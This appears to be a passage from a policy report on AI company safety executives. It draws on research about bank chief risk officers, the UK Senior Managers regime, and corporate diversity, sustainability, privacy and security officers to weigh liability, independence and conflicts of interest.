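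But liability can fall on the wrong person. If a law punished OpenAI's head of preparedness, who only advises, for a disastrous release, whoever had overruled her could let her take the blame. Any liability for a release should therefore fall on those with the right to decide. For a Risk Report at Anthropic, both the chief executive and the RSO would be liable.

Personal liability might also make the job harder to fill. Good candidates could refuse it or demand much higher pay, and the company might end up with whoever worried least about the legal risk. An officer who accepted would have reasons to block safe models, and perhaps to avoid writing down doubts that a prosecutor could later read. Avoiding written records is worse, because a company can't fix problems that its staff are afraid to record.

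The standard the officer would have to meet is also unclear. Experts still disagree about how many failures are tolerable in a filter that blocks questions about weapons, and SB 53 leaves developers to set their own thresholds. After a catastrophe, almost any earlier judgment would look careless. Punishing the officer would also do little to compensate victims, since almost no individual could pay for a billion dollars of damage.

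These objections are much weaker against liability for lying. An officer may not know whether a model is safe, but she can find out whether the company ran the tests it described, whether the published results match the internal ones, and whether the promised safeguards are switched on. A law could require her to certify these facts and punish her only for statements she knew were false. SB 53 already bans companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and legislators could extend a similar rule to the person who signs. They would also need to give her access to the test results, because otherwise her colleagues could choose which results she saw.

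## Chief risk officers and personal accountability in banks

Some large US banks already had chief risk officers (CROs) in 1994, and British banks have had to assign responsibilities to named senior managers since 2016. Researchers can therefore compare appointments and losses over many years, which is not yet possible for AI companies. Their findings conflict. Some studies link strong risk management to smaller losses, while others suggest that appointing a CRO has no effect or even encourages risk-taking.

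Much of the difficulty is in separating cause from effect. A bank that plans to take bigger risks may hire a CRO to manage them, in which case the risk-taking led to the appointment (reverse causation). A bank with a cautious culture may both appoint a powerful CRO and avoid bad loans, which would make the CRO look effective even if she had no effect.

### Stronger risk management, smaller losses

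Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 large US bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the assets of the US banking system in 2007. The score combined six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a CRO or an equivalent
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
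- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

Ellul and Yerramilli set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to features that tend to rise and fall together.

They then compared the scores with each bank's tail risk, the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with scores one standard deviation higher had 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical model. That would reduce the average loss on a very bad day from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%, a difference of roughly $25 million to $62 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

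The pattern also held during the financial crisis. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

The CRO's contribution to this is much less clear. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a CRO, so having one can't explain why some banks did better than others that year. Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the CRO's relative pay separately from the quality of the board's risk committee. In the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid CRO. Over the whole period, banks with better-paid CROs had lower tail risk, but within the same bank over time, neither the CRO's pay nor the committee's quality had a significant effect by itself.

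Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate cause from effect by using the previous year's score to predict risk and by comparing each bank with itself over time as well as with other banks. They also found that the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998, the year of Russia's financial crisis, had weaker risk management in the following decade and didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk that produces both weak controls and large losses.

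To get around this, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own caution can't explain what its peers did. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk. This is good evidence that risk management itself helps, but banks of similar size may have other things in common, such as the attention they get from supervisors. Ellul and Yerramilli believe changes in a bank's appetite for risk explain part of the pattern.

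### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whom the CRO reported to. They collected data on 372 banks for 2006, the last full year before the crisis, but could establish the reporting line for only about 85 of the larger ones. They measured each bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and its return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital).

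Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better than other banks in the sample, and those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Aebi and colleagues found no significant effect for most of the other risk management features they tested. They attribute the difference between reporting lines to a conflict of interest between the chief executive, who tends to pursue growth, and the CRO, who is supposed to limit the risks taken to achieve it.

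Reverse causation is unlikely here, because losses in 2008 can't have determined who reported to whom in 2006. A more serious worry is that a cautious board might have both required the CRO to report to it directly and kept the bank away from risky mortgages. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no statistical means of ruling this out. Their result is consistent with that of Ellul and Yerramilli, whose conclusions changed little when they added reporting to the board to their index. But neither study shows that changing who the CRO reports to would make a bank safer.

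Aebi and colleagues also point out that a strong CRO can be costly in good times. Before the crisis, banks were earning returns on equity of around 30%, and a bank whose CRO insisted on less risk would have earned less than its rivals. Ellul and Yerramilli found that shareholders of banks with strong risk management got higher returns only in the crisis years. A CRO may therefore appear to cost the bank money for a decade before anyone can tell she was right, and she needs enough protection to keep her job until then.

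### When CROs encouraged more risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, reached a much less flattering conclusion. They studied derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. A bank can use them to insure itself against losses or to gamble. The data ran from 1995 to 2010 and, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), covered the 157 largest US banks.

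Many banks appointed CROs after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, according to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015). The new officers were supposed to monitor the banks' exposure to risk, but banks that appointed one went on to hold more of the new and untested derivatives.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest two reasons. One is that the new CROs had learned to maximize risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken, rather than to minimize risk. Suppose a bank's rules allow it to lose up to $100 million on a bad day, and its current investments would lose at most $60 million. An officer who wants to minimize risk welcomes the $40 million margin, but one who wants to maximize risk-adjusted returns regards it as wasted and may recommend derivatives that use it up. Pernell told the American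 Sociological Association that CROs came to think such a margin for error "didn't serve shareholders".

The other reason is moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to behave less responsibly after doing something responsible. A bank that had appointed a CRO appeared to have dealt with risk. Pernell told the University of Toronto that managers in other departments then had less reason to police their own risk-taking, because somebody senior was already doing it.

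Both explanations are plausible, but reverse causation is a bigger problem for this finding than for the previous two. A bank that planned to trade more derivatives would have good reason to hire a CRO first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk management, which they interpret as riskier banks protecting themselves. The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right, because under both the bank hires the CRO before trading most of the derivatives.

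Trading more derivatives doesn't necessarily lead to bigger losses. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more of them had slightly lower tail risk, although the difference was too small to matter. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin may therefore be right that CROs encouraged derivatives, and Ellul and Yerramilli may also be right that good risk management reduced the worst losses.

### When the law required a CRO

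The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the crisis, made it possible to study banks that appointed a CRO because the law required it, not by choice. The act and its implementing rules required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. Risk fell almost everywhere after the crisis, so the paper tested whether it fell further at the banks forced to change.

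Requiring banks to appoint a CRO did not reduce their risk, and if anything the result went the wrong way. Share price volatility, which measures how much the price moves from day to day, fell at both groups of banks, but it fell less at those that had to appoint a CRO. The gap was equal to 23% of the typical bank's volatility.

This is weak evidence of harm because it depends on only four banks. Of the 23 banks above the $50 billion threshold, 19 already had a CRO. Those 19 had also become much riskier during the crisis, so their risk had more room to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the apparent harm disappeared.

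The evidence on risk committees is better. Researchers compared 14 banks that the law forced to set up or improve a risk committee with 38 that already had one. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should be similar in most other ways. Neither comparison showed that a committee reduced risk.

In a later version with data up to 2018, they ran 120 variations of their analysis, covering both committees and CROs. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), their summary of the work, reports that risk was significantly lower in 3% of the variations, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%.

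Because the law determined which banks had to act, reverse causation is much less of a problem in this study than in the others. Its weakness is that it covers few banks, at least for CROs. The researchers suggest that some banks may have appointed officers without giving them any power. Others may have taken more risk because the new oversight made them feel safe, which would cancel out reductions elsewhere.

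### Reconciling the results

| Study | Banks | What it compared | Result | Main doubt about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 US bank holding companies | Stronger and weaker risk management | Tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower for each standard deviation | A cautious culture may explain part of it |
| Aebi and colleagues | About 85 with known reporting lines | CROs reporting to the board and to the chief executive | Better results in the crisis if the CRO reported to the board | A cautious board may explain both |
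| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | 157 large US banks | Banks with and without a CRO | More new derivatives at banks with a CRO | Banks planning to trade more may have hired CROs |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 23 US banks above $50 billion | Banks forced to appoint a CRO and banks that already had one | No reliable effect | Only four banks had to appoint one |

The findings are easier to reconcile if the CRO title matters less than the officer's standing and the board's oversight. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin and Balasubramanyan and colleagues both studied whether a bank had a CRO. In the two more favorable studies, the researchers examined how senior the officer was, whom the officer reported to and how good the board's committee was. A bank could satisfy the Dodd-Frank rule by appointing a CRO whom nobody listened to, but it would score poorly on Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

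Even officers of similar rank can do quite different jobs. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of bank CROs, found that some saw themselves as expert advisers on major business decisions, while others wanted to build risk formally into how the bank measured performance. Averaging across banks could easily hide an effect that some of these officers had.

It also seems to matter whether the bank wanted the oversight. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, by René Stulz, James Tompkins and others, found no fall in risk at banks that Dodd-Frank forced to set up a risk committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily were less risky, especially if the committee's members had expertise in risk. The researchers also learned from interviews that committees actively monitored managers and did not just approve their proposals.

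But the banks that set up a committee voluntarily may already have been less risky. In the working-paper version, Stulz, Tompkins and their colleagues report that setting up a committee didn't reduce a bank's risk on average. A senior, independent CRO probably helps a bank whose directors want to control risk, but a law requiring the post probably can't make them want to.

### How the UK makes managers answerable

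Besides requiring a bank to create a post, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime marked a shift from collective to individual responsibility when it started in 2016 (Hickman, 2022, *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*). After the financial crisis, regulators had struggled to punish anyone at the top of the failed banks because so many decisions had gone through committees. By December 2019, the regime also covered most other financial firms.

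The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises how safely banks are run, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets. The regulators must approve anyone before they become chief executive, CRO or head of another key function. The bank's application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the manager will answer for. The bank must also keep a map of all these responsibilities, so that the regulators can spot anything nobody is responsible for. Each year, the bank itself must certify that staff below this level whose work could cause serious harm are fit for their jobs.

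If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can fine the senior manager responsible for that area. They have to show that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Suppose a trading desk secretly exceeds its limits and loses £200 million. A CRO who had checked the desk's figures, questioned an odd result and told the board about it would have a good defense, but one who had done nothing about three warnings would not. Regulators therefore punish careless work rather than bad outcomes. This partly answers the worry that any judgment looks negligent after a disaster.

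The UK's rules also reduce the danger of moral licensing. If only the CRO were answerable, the head of trading could leave risk to her. But he has his own statement of responsibilities, so he can't use the CRO's existence as an excuse.

### Two fines

In May 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430. He had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a recently hired executive. The regulators decided that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, because he had a conflict of interest and should have stayed out of the matter. He kept his job. The case is a useful precedent for anyone who has to warn a powerful chief executive, but it concerned Staley's own conduct rather than his supervision of others.

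In 2018 TSB, another British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many customers out. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough.

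Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's and came five years after the failure. The fine alone might not deter a manager much, but a public finding that someone did the job badly can end a career in a profession where each new post needs a regulator's approval. Neither man was a CRO, so the cases show what senior managers in general risk, but not how the regime has affected risk officers.

### The 2020 evaluation and the reforms

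The PRA reviewed its own regime in the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the senior managers and certification regime* (2020), the PRA concluded that senior managers were taking more responsibility for their actions and that firms and the regulator could more easily hold them to account. About 95% of the firms the PRA surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behavior. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the senior managers and certification regime* also mentions a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unwelcome effect.

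The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* points out that the PRA surveyed only 120 of the roughly 1,500 firms it supervised, less than a tenth. These firms were also telling their own regulator whether its rules worked, and few would want to admit that the rules had made no difference to how their managers behaved. Everyone Reid interviewed asked to remain anonymous because the subject was so sensitive, which suggests that they didn't feel free to speak openly.

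A more convincing evaluation would have compared conduct instead of opinions. Banks came under the regime in 2016, but many other financial firms didn't until the end of 2019, so researchers could have checked whether misconduct fell faster at banks than at those firms in those years. The two groups differ in many ways, but the comparison would not have depended on firms' descriptions of themselves.

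The number of fines is also a poor measure of the regime's success. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision and acknowledges that cases take a long time. Most of the regime's effect may come from ordinary conversations, in which a supervisor can open a statement of responsibilities and ask the named person why a problem hasn't been solved.

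In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), the government promised to reduce the regime's burden on firms without undermining its overall effect. It proposed to take the annual certification of less senior staff out of statute, and to let the regulators cut the number of posts that need their approval in advance. It also noted that the regulators had already become faster at deciding applications.

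If a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a bank can use a stand-in for 12 weeks without approval. In July 2025, the regulators proposed that the bank should only have to submit its application within that time, so the stand-in could stay while they considered it. Final rules are planned for 2026. This looser rule would still set a deadline for finding a successor. OpenAI faced no such deadline when its head of preparedness post was empty.

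### What banks have that AI companies lack

In the bank studies, risk officers seem to do best when they are senior, report directly to the board, and face directors who understand risk and meet often. It also helps if the board has already decided how much risk the bank may take. The officer can then point to a limit the directors set instead of defending her own opinion. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies, found that those whose boards adopted such "risk appetite" practices performed significantly better.

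A frontier developer could adopt all of this immediately. Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Officer shares decisions with the board, is closer to this model than OpenAI, whose preparedness leaders report to the head of safety. Other conditions are harder for a company to create by itself.

Bank regulators vet chief risk officers, and an officer who disagrees with her chief executive knows that a supervisor may soon ask her about it. New laws require AI companies to publish frameworks and report incidents, but no authority interviews candidates for Responsible Scaling Officer or asks why the last one left. No supervisor regularly questions AI safety executives either, though the EU's AI Office could eventually take on that role.

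Banks can also check their risk estimates against actual losses. They measure tail risk using the worst 5% of trading days, about a dozen a year, so a CRO soon learns whether her estimates were too optimistic. AI companies have no such data on AI-assisted pandemics, because there have been none. They can count smaller failures, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous question, but these counts don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. It may therefore never be possible to show whether a safety officer prevented a catastrophe or was far too cautious.

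The third difference is the labor market. Only 40% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a CRO in 1994, but by 2008 all of them did. A CRO who loses her job for refusing a bad investment can now apply to many other banks. If Anthropic dismissed its Responsible Scaling Officer for refusing to approve a Risk Report, hardly any other company would have an equivalent post. A large profession also lets regulators compare what an officer did with what competent people in the same job usually do. Without that comparison, it is difficult to say which steps were reasonable.

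A profession can also teach its members bad habits. If Pernell, Jung and Dobbin are right, banks hired CROs from a profession that had taught them to treat safety margins as waste. Safety executives who move between competing AI developers could pick up a similar habit and judge a safety filter by how little it delays a launch.

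## Sustainability, privacy, compliance and security chiefs

AI safety executives are too few and too new for a statistical study, but many other companies have put a specialist in charge of sustainability, diversity, privacy or security. Studies of diversity staff report the most encouraging results. For sustainability chiefs, one study finds clear benefits, another finds none on average, and a third finds that companies with such a chief pollute more.

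### Making someone responsible for diversity

A company that wants more women and black people in management can train its managers to recognize bias, or it can make somebody responsible for the result. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared these approaches at 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They asked each workplace which programs it had used and when, and combined the answers with the annual staffing reports that employers file with the government. They had a median of 25 years of data per workplace, so they could compare each one before and after a change.

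The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. An affirmative action plan is a yearly document that sets goals for representation. During the study period, federal rules required contractors to write one and put a staff member in charge of it.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
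| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Evaluating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |

The change in odds is slightly larger than the change in shares. If 20% of managers are white women, the odds are 20 to 80, and an 11% rise in the odds brings their share to just under 22%.

Staff, committees and plans, which all make a person or group responsible, did better than attempts to change individual managers. Training also worked better at workplaces that had made someone responsible. Kalev and colleagues argue that when everyone shares a goal but nobody has it as their main job, busy managers put production and budgets first. The estimates for women were higher for committees than for full-time staff, so the responsibility may not have to rest with one officer.

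The gains were small in absolute terms. Full-time staff raised the share of black men among managers from 2.1% to 2.4%. The government reports also combine all management jobs above first-line supervisor, so the study can't show whether anyone reached top management.

Gradual change that began before companies hired diversity staff probably doesn't explain this pattern. Kalev and colleagues looked for signs of change two and three years before each program began, and they repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted the program at some point. The results were much the same. However, a new chief executive who hired a diversity manager and promoted more women in the same year could still produce the pattern.

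### Three studies of sustainability chiefs

Fu, Tang and Chen (2020) studied large US companies in the S&P 500 from 2005 to 2014 in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*. They measured responsible activity, such as investing to cut carbon emissions, separately from irresponsible activity, such as polluting a river. Chen reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer* that, across 442 firms, having a sustainability chief was associated with 1.342 more units of responsible activity and 3.338 fewer units of irresponsible activity. The decrease in irresponsible activity was about two and a half times the increase in responsible activity.

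Fu and colleagues attribute this to what executives pay attention to. Selling an unsafe product draws far more criticism than generous sick leave draws praise, so the officer and her colleagues concentrate on avoiding harm. This half of the result is more relevant to an AI safety executive, whose job is mostly to prevent harm.

The reduction in harmful conduct was larger at firms whose boards had a sustainability committee. According to the journal abstract, a committee also strengthened the officer's effect on good works, but INSEAD Knowledge reports that it weakened that effect, perhaps because the officer and the directors had different ideas about what counts as doing good.

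*The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance* (Peters, Romi and Sanchez, 2019) found a much weaker effect. It followed 419 firms from 2002 to 2008, including 79 that appointed their first sustainability chief, and found no improvement on average. Firms that already performed well improved, but only after three years. Poor performers did not improve, and they got worse at first if the new officer had no background in sustainability. If AI companies are similar, a safety executive would need several years to have an effect, and none of OpenAI's heads of preparedness stayed a full year.

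The least favorable study used emissions instead of ratings. In *Do Chief Sustainability Officers Make Companies Greener?*, Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi (2019) examined S&P 500 firms that had to report their toxic emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 2006 and 2011. Firms with a sustainability chief polluted more, but the officer had a positive influence under strict environmental regulation. Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi suggest that enforcement makes it easier to monitor pollution and hold firms accountable for it.

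The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Peters and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies with a sustainability chief were more likely to be in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index. The index's administrators appear to count the post in a company's favor. If other raters do the same, a company can improve its score, but not its emissions figures, just by making the appointment.

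### Companies that appoint an officer are already different

*Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) attributes companies' decisions to appoint sustainability chiefs to competition for public approval, which chief executives notice when their rivals' conduct changes. *Out of character* (2021), a study of Fortune 500 companies, found that firms were more likely to copy another company's new corporate responsibility post if the chief executive who created it was politically conservative.

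As in the bank studies, these differences can bias a comparison in either direction. For example, a chemical company that plans to open a dirty factory might hire a sustainability chief to deal with the complaints, and she would then appear to have caused the extra pollution.

Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi tried to correct for this with propensity score matching, which pairs firms that have an officer with firms that don't but were about equally likely to appoint one. But researchers can match firms only on things they can measure, such as size or industry, and the data probably doesn't include plans for a new factory.

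### When better reporting looks like worse conduct

A good officer may also uncover problems that nobody recorded before. Suppose a company has 100 security incidents a year and detects 20 of them. A new security chief halves the number of incidents to 50 and installs better monitoring, which detects 80% of them. Recorded incidents rise from 20 to 40, so a researcher who saw only the records would conclude that the security chief had failed.

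This makes it hard to tell whether chief information security officers prevent breaches, because researchers usually have to rely on the breaches that companies disclose. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that firms whose boards had a technology committee reported more breaches than other firms, mainly when the committee was new. The committees may have improved detection, or boards may have set them up because the firms were already attractive targets, so the finding doesn't show that the committees made firms less safe.

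The number of women in management is less prone to this problem, because appointing a diversity officer doesn't reveal previously uncounted managers. A company could relabel junior jobs as management, but Kalev and colleagues got the same results after excluding the few workplaces with sudden jumps.

A new safety executive at an AI company might improve the tests for dangerous abilities and so find more of these abilities. An increase in reported dangers in her first year would therefore be a poor reason to fire her.

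### How a post can satisfy the law without changing the firm

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the best-known account of symbolic compliance by studying how employers responded to US civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do. It was also easier to enforce against bad procedures than against unequal results. Employers responded by creating offices and written policies as visible signs of their commitment.

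An office like this can be weak, because its staff have to persuade managers who are judged on sales or output and who can ignore their advice on hiring. The firm still benefits, because judges often accept the existence of the office as evidence of good faith. Over time, having the office may come to count as obeying the law. Edelman's theory holds even if the managers who set up the office sincerely believe in it.

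California's frontier AI law has some of the features that Edelman thought would produce this outcome. Its requirement on internal governance is loose enough that a company could satisfy it by describing a safety executive whom colleagues ignore.

A post that starts as a symbol can still become useful. Edelman and a colleague found that equal opportunity departments didn't increase diversity directly, but they expanded recruitment programs that did. Kalev and colleagues measured recruitment separately and still found a benefit from full-time diversity staff. A specialist hired for appearances may take the job seriously and find allies.

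### Privacy officers in five countries

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, law professors at Berkeley, studied how privacy officers gain influence. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed US chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. They later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the UK, and conducted more than 100 interviews in all, including with engineers and regulators.

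In an interview with the law professor Daniel Solove, they said the leading firms had senior privacy chiefs with access to the board. These chiefs spent part of their time with regulators and campaigners, and brought those groups' concerns into the company before they became scandals. Their trained staff inside the business units could influence a product while engineers were still designing it.

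Bamberger and Mulligan found this pattern mainly in the United States and Germany. Privacy chiefs in France, Spain and the UK had less influence, and French and Spanish firms tended to treat privacy as a matter of formal compliance. These findings were surprising because Europe had stricter privacy laws than the US. In the US, privacy chiefs' influence had grown with pressure from regulators, campaigners, the market and the press.

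Their example of a firm that changed is Yahoo. In 2004 it gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. A few years later it fought a US National Security Agency demand for customer data in a secret court. Between the two events, Yahoo gave its privacy staff more power and money and started a human rights program, while the law stayed the same. But Yahoo also went through a congressional hearing, lawsuits and public condemnation, any of which could have changed its behavior without a stronger privacy team.

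The interviews show how respected officers work, but they are weaker evidence that those officers protect privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with good reputations, so they would have missed firms with a senior, well-connected privacy chief who achieved nothing. Waldman (2018) built on their research but studied engineers, because privacy has to be a priority for the people who design the product.

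### The EU's data protection officers

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, including those whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. The officer must report to the highest level of management and have the resources she needs. The organization may not dismiss or penalize her for doing her job. Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer no comparable protection.

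Mulligan and Bamberger, in *The Modern Privacy Function*, doubted that a legal duty to have a privacy chief would by itself spread good practice through a firm. Later evidence partly supports that doubt. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported on a survey with more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the necessary skills and clearly defined duties. But regulators also found organizations that had no officer although the law required one, officers with too few resources, and officers who did not report to top management. These results are mostly officers' own accounts of their working conditions, so they don't establish whether personal data became safer.

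### Facebook's compliance officers

In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that required it to put one or more employees in charge of a privacy program. Having someone in charge was evidently not enough for the FTC, which in 2019 accused the company of violating the order, including its privacy program requirements. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

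The new order gave the responsible people much more protection and exposed them to more risk. A fact sheet from the FTC (2019) and its FTC press release set out how it works:

- Facebook must designate compliance officers. An independent privacy committee of the board approves them, and only that committee can remove them.
- The compliance officers and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must separately certify every quarter that the company complies with its privacy program, and every year that it complies with the whole order. Anyone who signs a false certification risks personal civil and criminal penalties.
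- An outside assessor examines the program, meets the committee without management present and reports to the FTC.

Zuckerberg controls most of Facebook's votes, so an ordinary board committee might have offered little protection. The order therefore requires two-thirds of the voting shares to remove a committee member without cause. The FTC majority pointed out that this was more than he controlled.

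This is one of the strongest designs for a corporate officer discussed here, because the chief executive alone can't fire an officer who refuses to certify. Zuckerberg must also sign his own certification, so he has a personal interest in hearing bad news from her before he signs.

Critics doubted that the order went far enough. Two of the five FTC commissioners dissented, as JD Supra notes. The U.S. District Court (2020) approved the settlement that April but called the alleged violations "stunning" and questioned whether the law was adequate. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* would have replaced the order with a stricter one. Meta rejected the accusations.

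The compliance officers' effect is hard to isolate because Facebook received a huge penalty, a new committee and a stronger assessor at the same time. The new accusations could mean that the officers failed, or that the assessor and the reporting rules exposed problems that would once have stayed hidden.

### The cases against Joe Sullivan and Tim Brown

Two US cases show the personal risks security chiefs can face. In November 2016, hackers told Uber that they had taken data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, was then helping the company respond to an FTC investigation of an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber publicly disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive.

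A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him in May 2023 to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Prosecutors did not charge anyone above him, although evidence at the trial indicated that he had told the chief executive at the time.

The case against Tim Brown, the security chief of the software company SolarWinds, ended differently, because no court found him liable. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, which thousands of customers installed before the attack was discovered in December 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued SolarWinds and Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most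 of the claims in July 2024 but allowed a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website to continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, not failing to prevent it, so an honest officer whose company is attacked has less to fear than headlines about the case might suggest. Brown's case is more worrying for such officers because he spent two years defending himself over statements made on his company's behalf. An AI safety executive could face a similar claim if she lets her company describe its safeguards as stronger than she believes they are. Before accepting the job, she would be wise to ask for the right to correct such statements.

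### Board access, money, outside pressure and targets

Outside pressure is the best supported of the conditions that seem to make an officer effective. Sustainability chiefs had a beneficial influence on pollution under strict regulation, and US privacy officers gained influence as regulators and campaigners became more active. In the diversity study, federal compliance reviews raised the odds for white women and black men by about 8% each, and discrimination lawsuits raised the odds for white women by 15%. Pressure can also partly replace an officer. Full-time diversity staff raised the odds for black men by about 27% at workplaces without federal contracts but only 10% at workplaces with them, perhaps because contractors already had to put someone in charge.

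The evidence that access to the board helps comes mainly from the privacy interviews and from the bank studies, where risk officers who reported to directors did better. US rules for federal contractors were based on a similar assumption, requiring the person in charge of an affirmative action plan to have "authority, resources, support of and access to top management", as quoted by Kalev and colleagues. President Trump revoked the legal basis for these rules in January 2025. None of the studies of sustainability, diversity or privacy officers tested access by itself, so access may partly reflect how much the board already cared.

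A budget is the least tested condition. Kalev and colleagues counted only full-time diversity staff, who cost money, but didn't compare large budgets with small ones. Committees did well without extra staff. Money probably matters more for a job like testing AI models, which needs specialists and computing power, than for reviewing who gets promoted.

Measurable targets seem to help even when firms miss them. An earlier study of 3,091 federal contractors, which Kalev and colleagues cite, found that hiring goals had positive effects although almost no firm met them. These effects are hard to attribute to the targets alone, because an affirmative action program can combine targets with an assigned officer, internal reporting and audits, as *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020) describes.

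A frontier developer could set a comparable target, such as a maximum failure rate for a filter that blocks questions about weapons. But the company could meet the target by testing the filter with easier questions, so the people responsible for meeting it should not choose the test.

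## Conflicts of interest: research duties and equity

A safety executive who also runs research has to judge her own work. One who owns shares in the company may lose money when she delays a launch. A company can fix one of these conflicts without fixing the other. For example, Anthropic could give its Responsible Scaling Officer no research duties and still pay the officer in shares.

### Running research and judging it

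Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic named RSO in October 2024, is also its chief science officer. In that job he guides the long-term research agenda and oversees new model development with other senior technical leaders, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). If he is still RSO, he approves the risk assessments of models he helped build.

OpenAI's safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, since July 2026. Unlike Kaplan, she has no stated part in release decisions under her company's framework, but she leads the people who gather the evidence for those decisions.

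The companies have a reasonable case for combining safety and research jobs, partly because safety decisions can require technical knowledge. For example, Anthropic's policy requires it to decide whether a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Someone who has never run a research group would find that hard to judge.

A research leader can also act earlier, which was part of Mark Chen's case for OpenAI's reorganization. If Glaese worries that a model will learn too much about viruses, she may be able to change the training data herself, whereas a separate safety officer would have to persuade someone else to do it.

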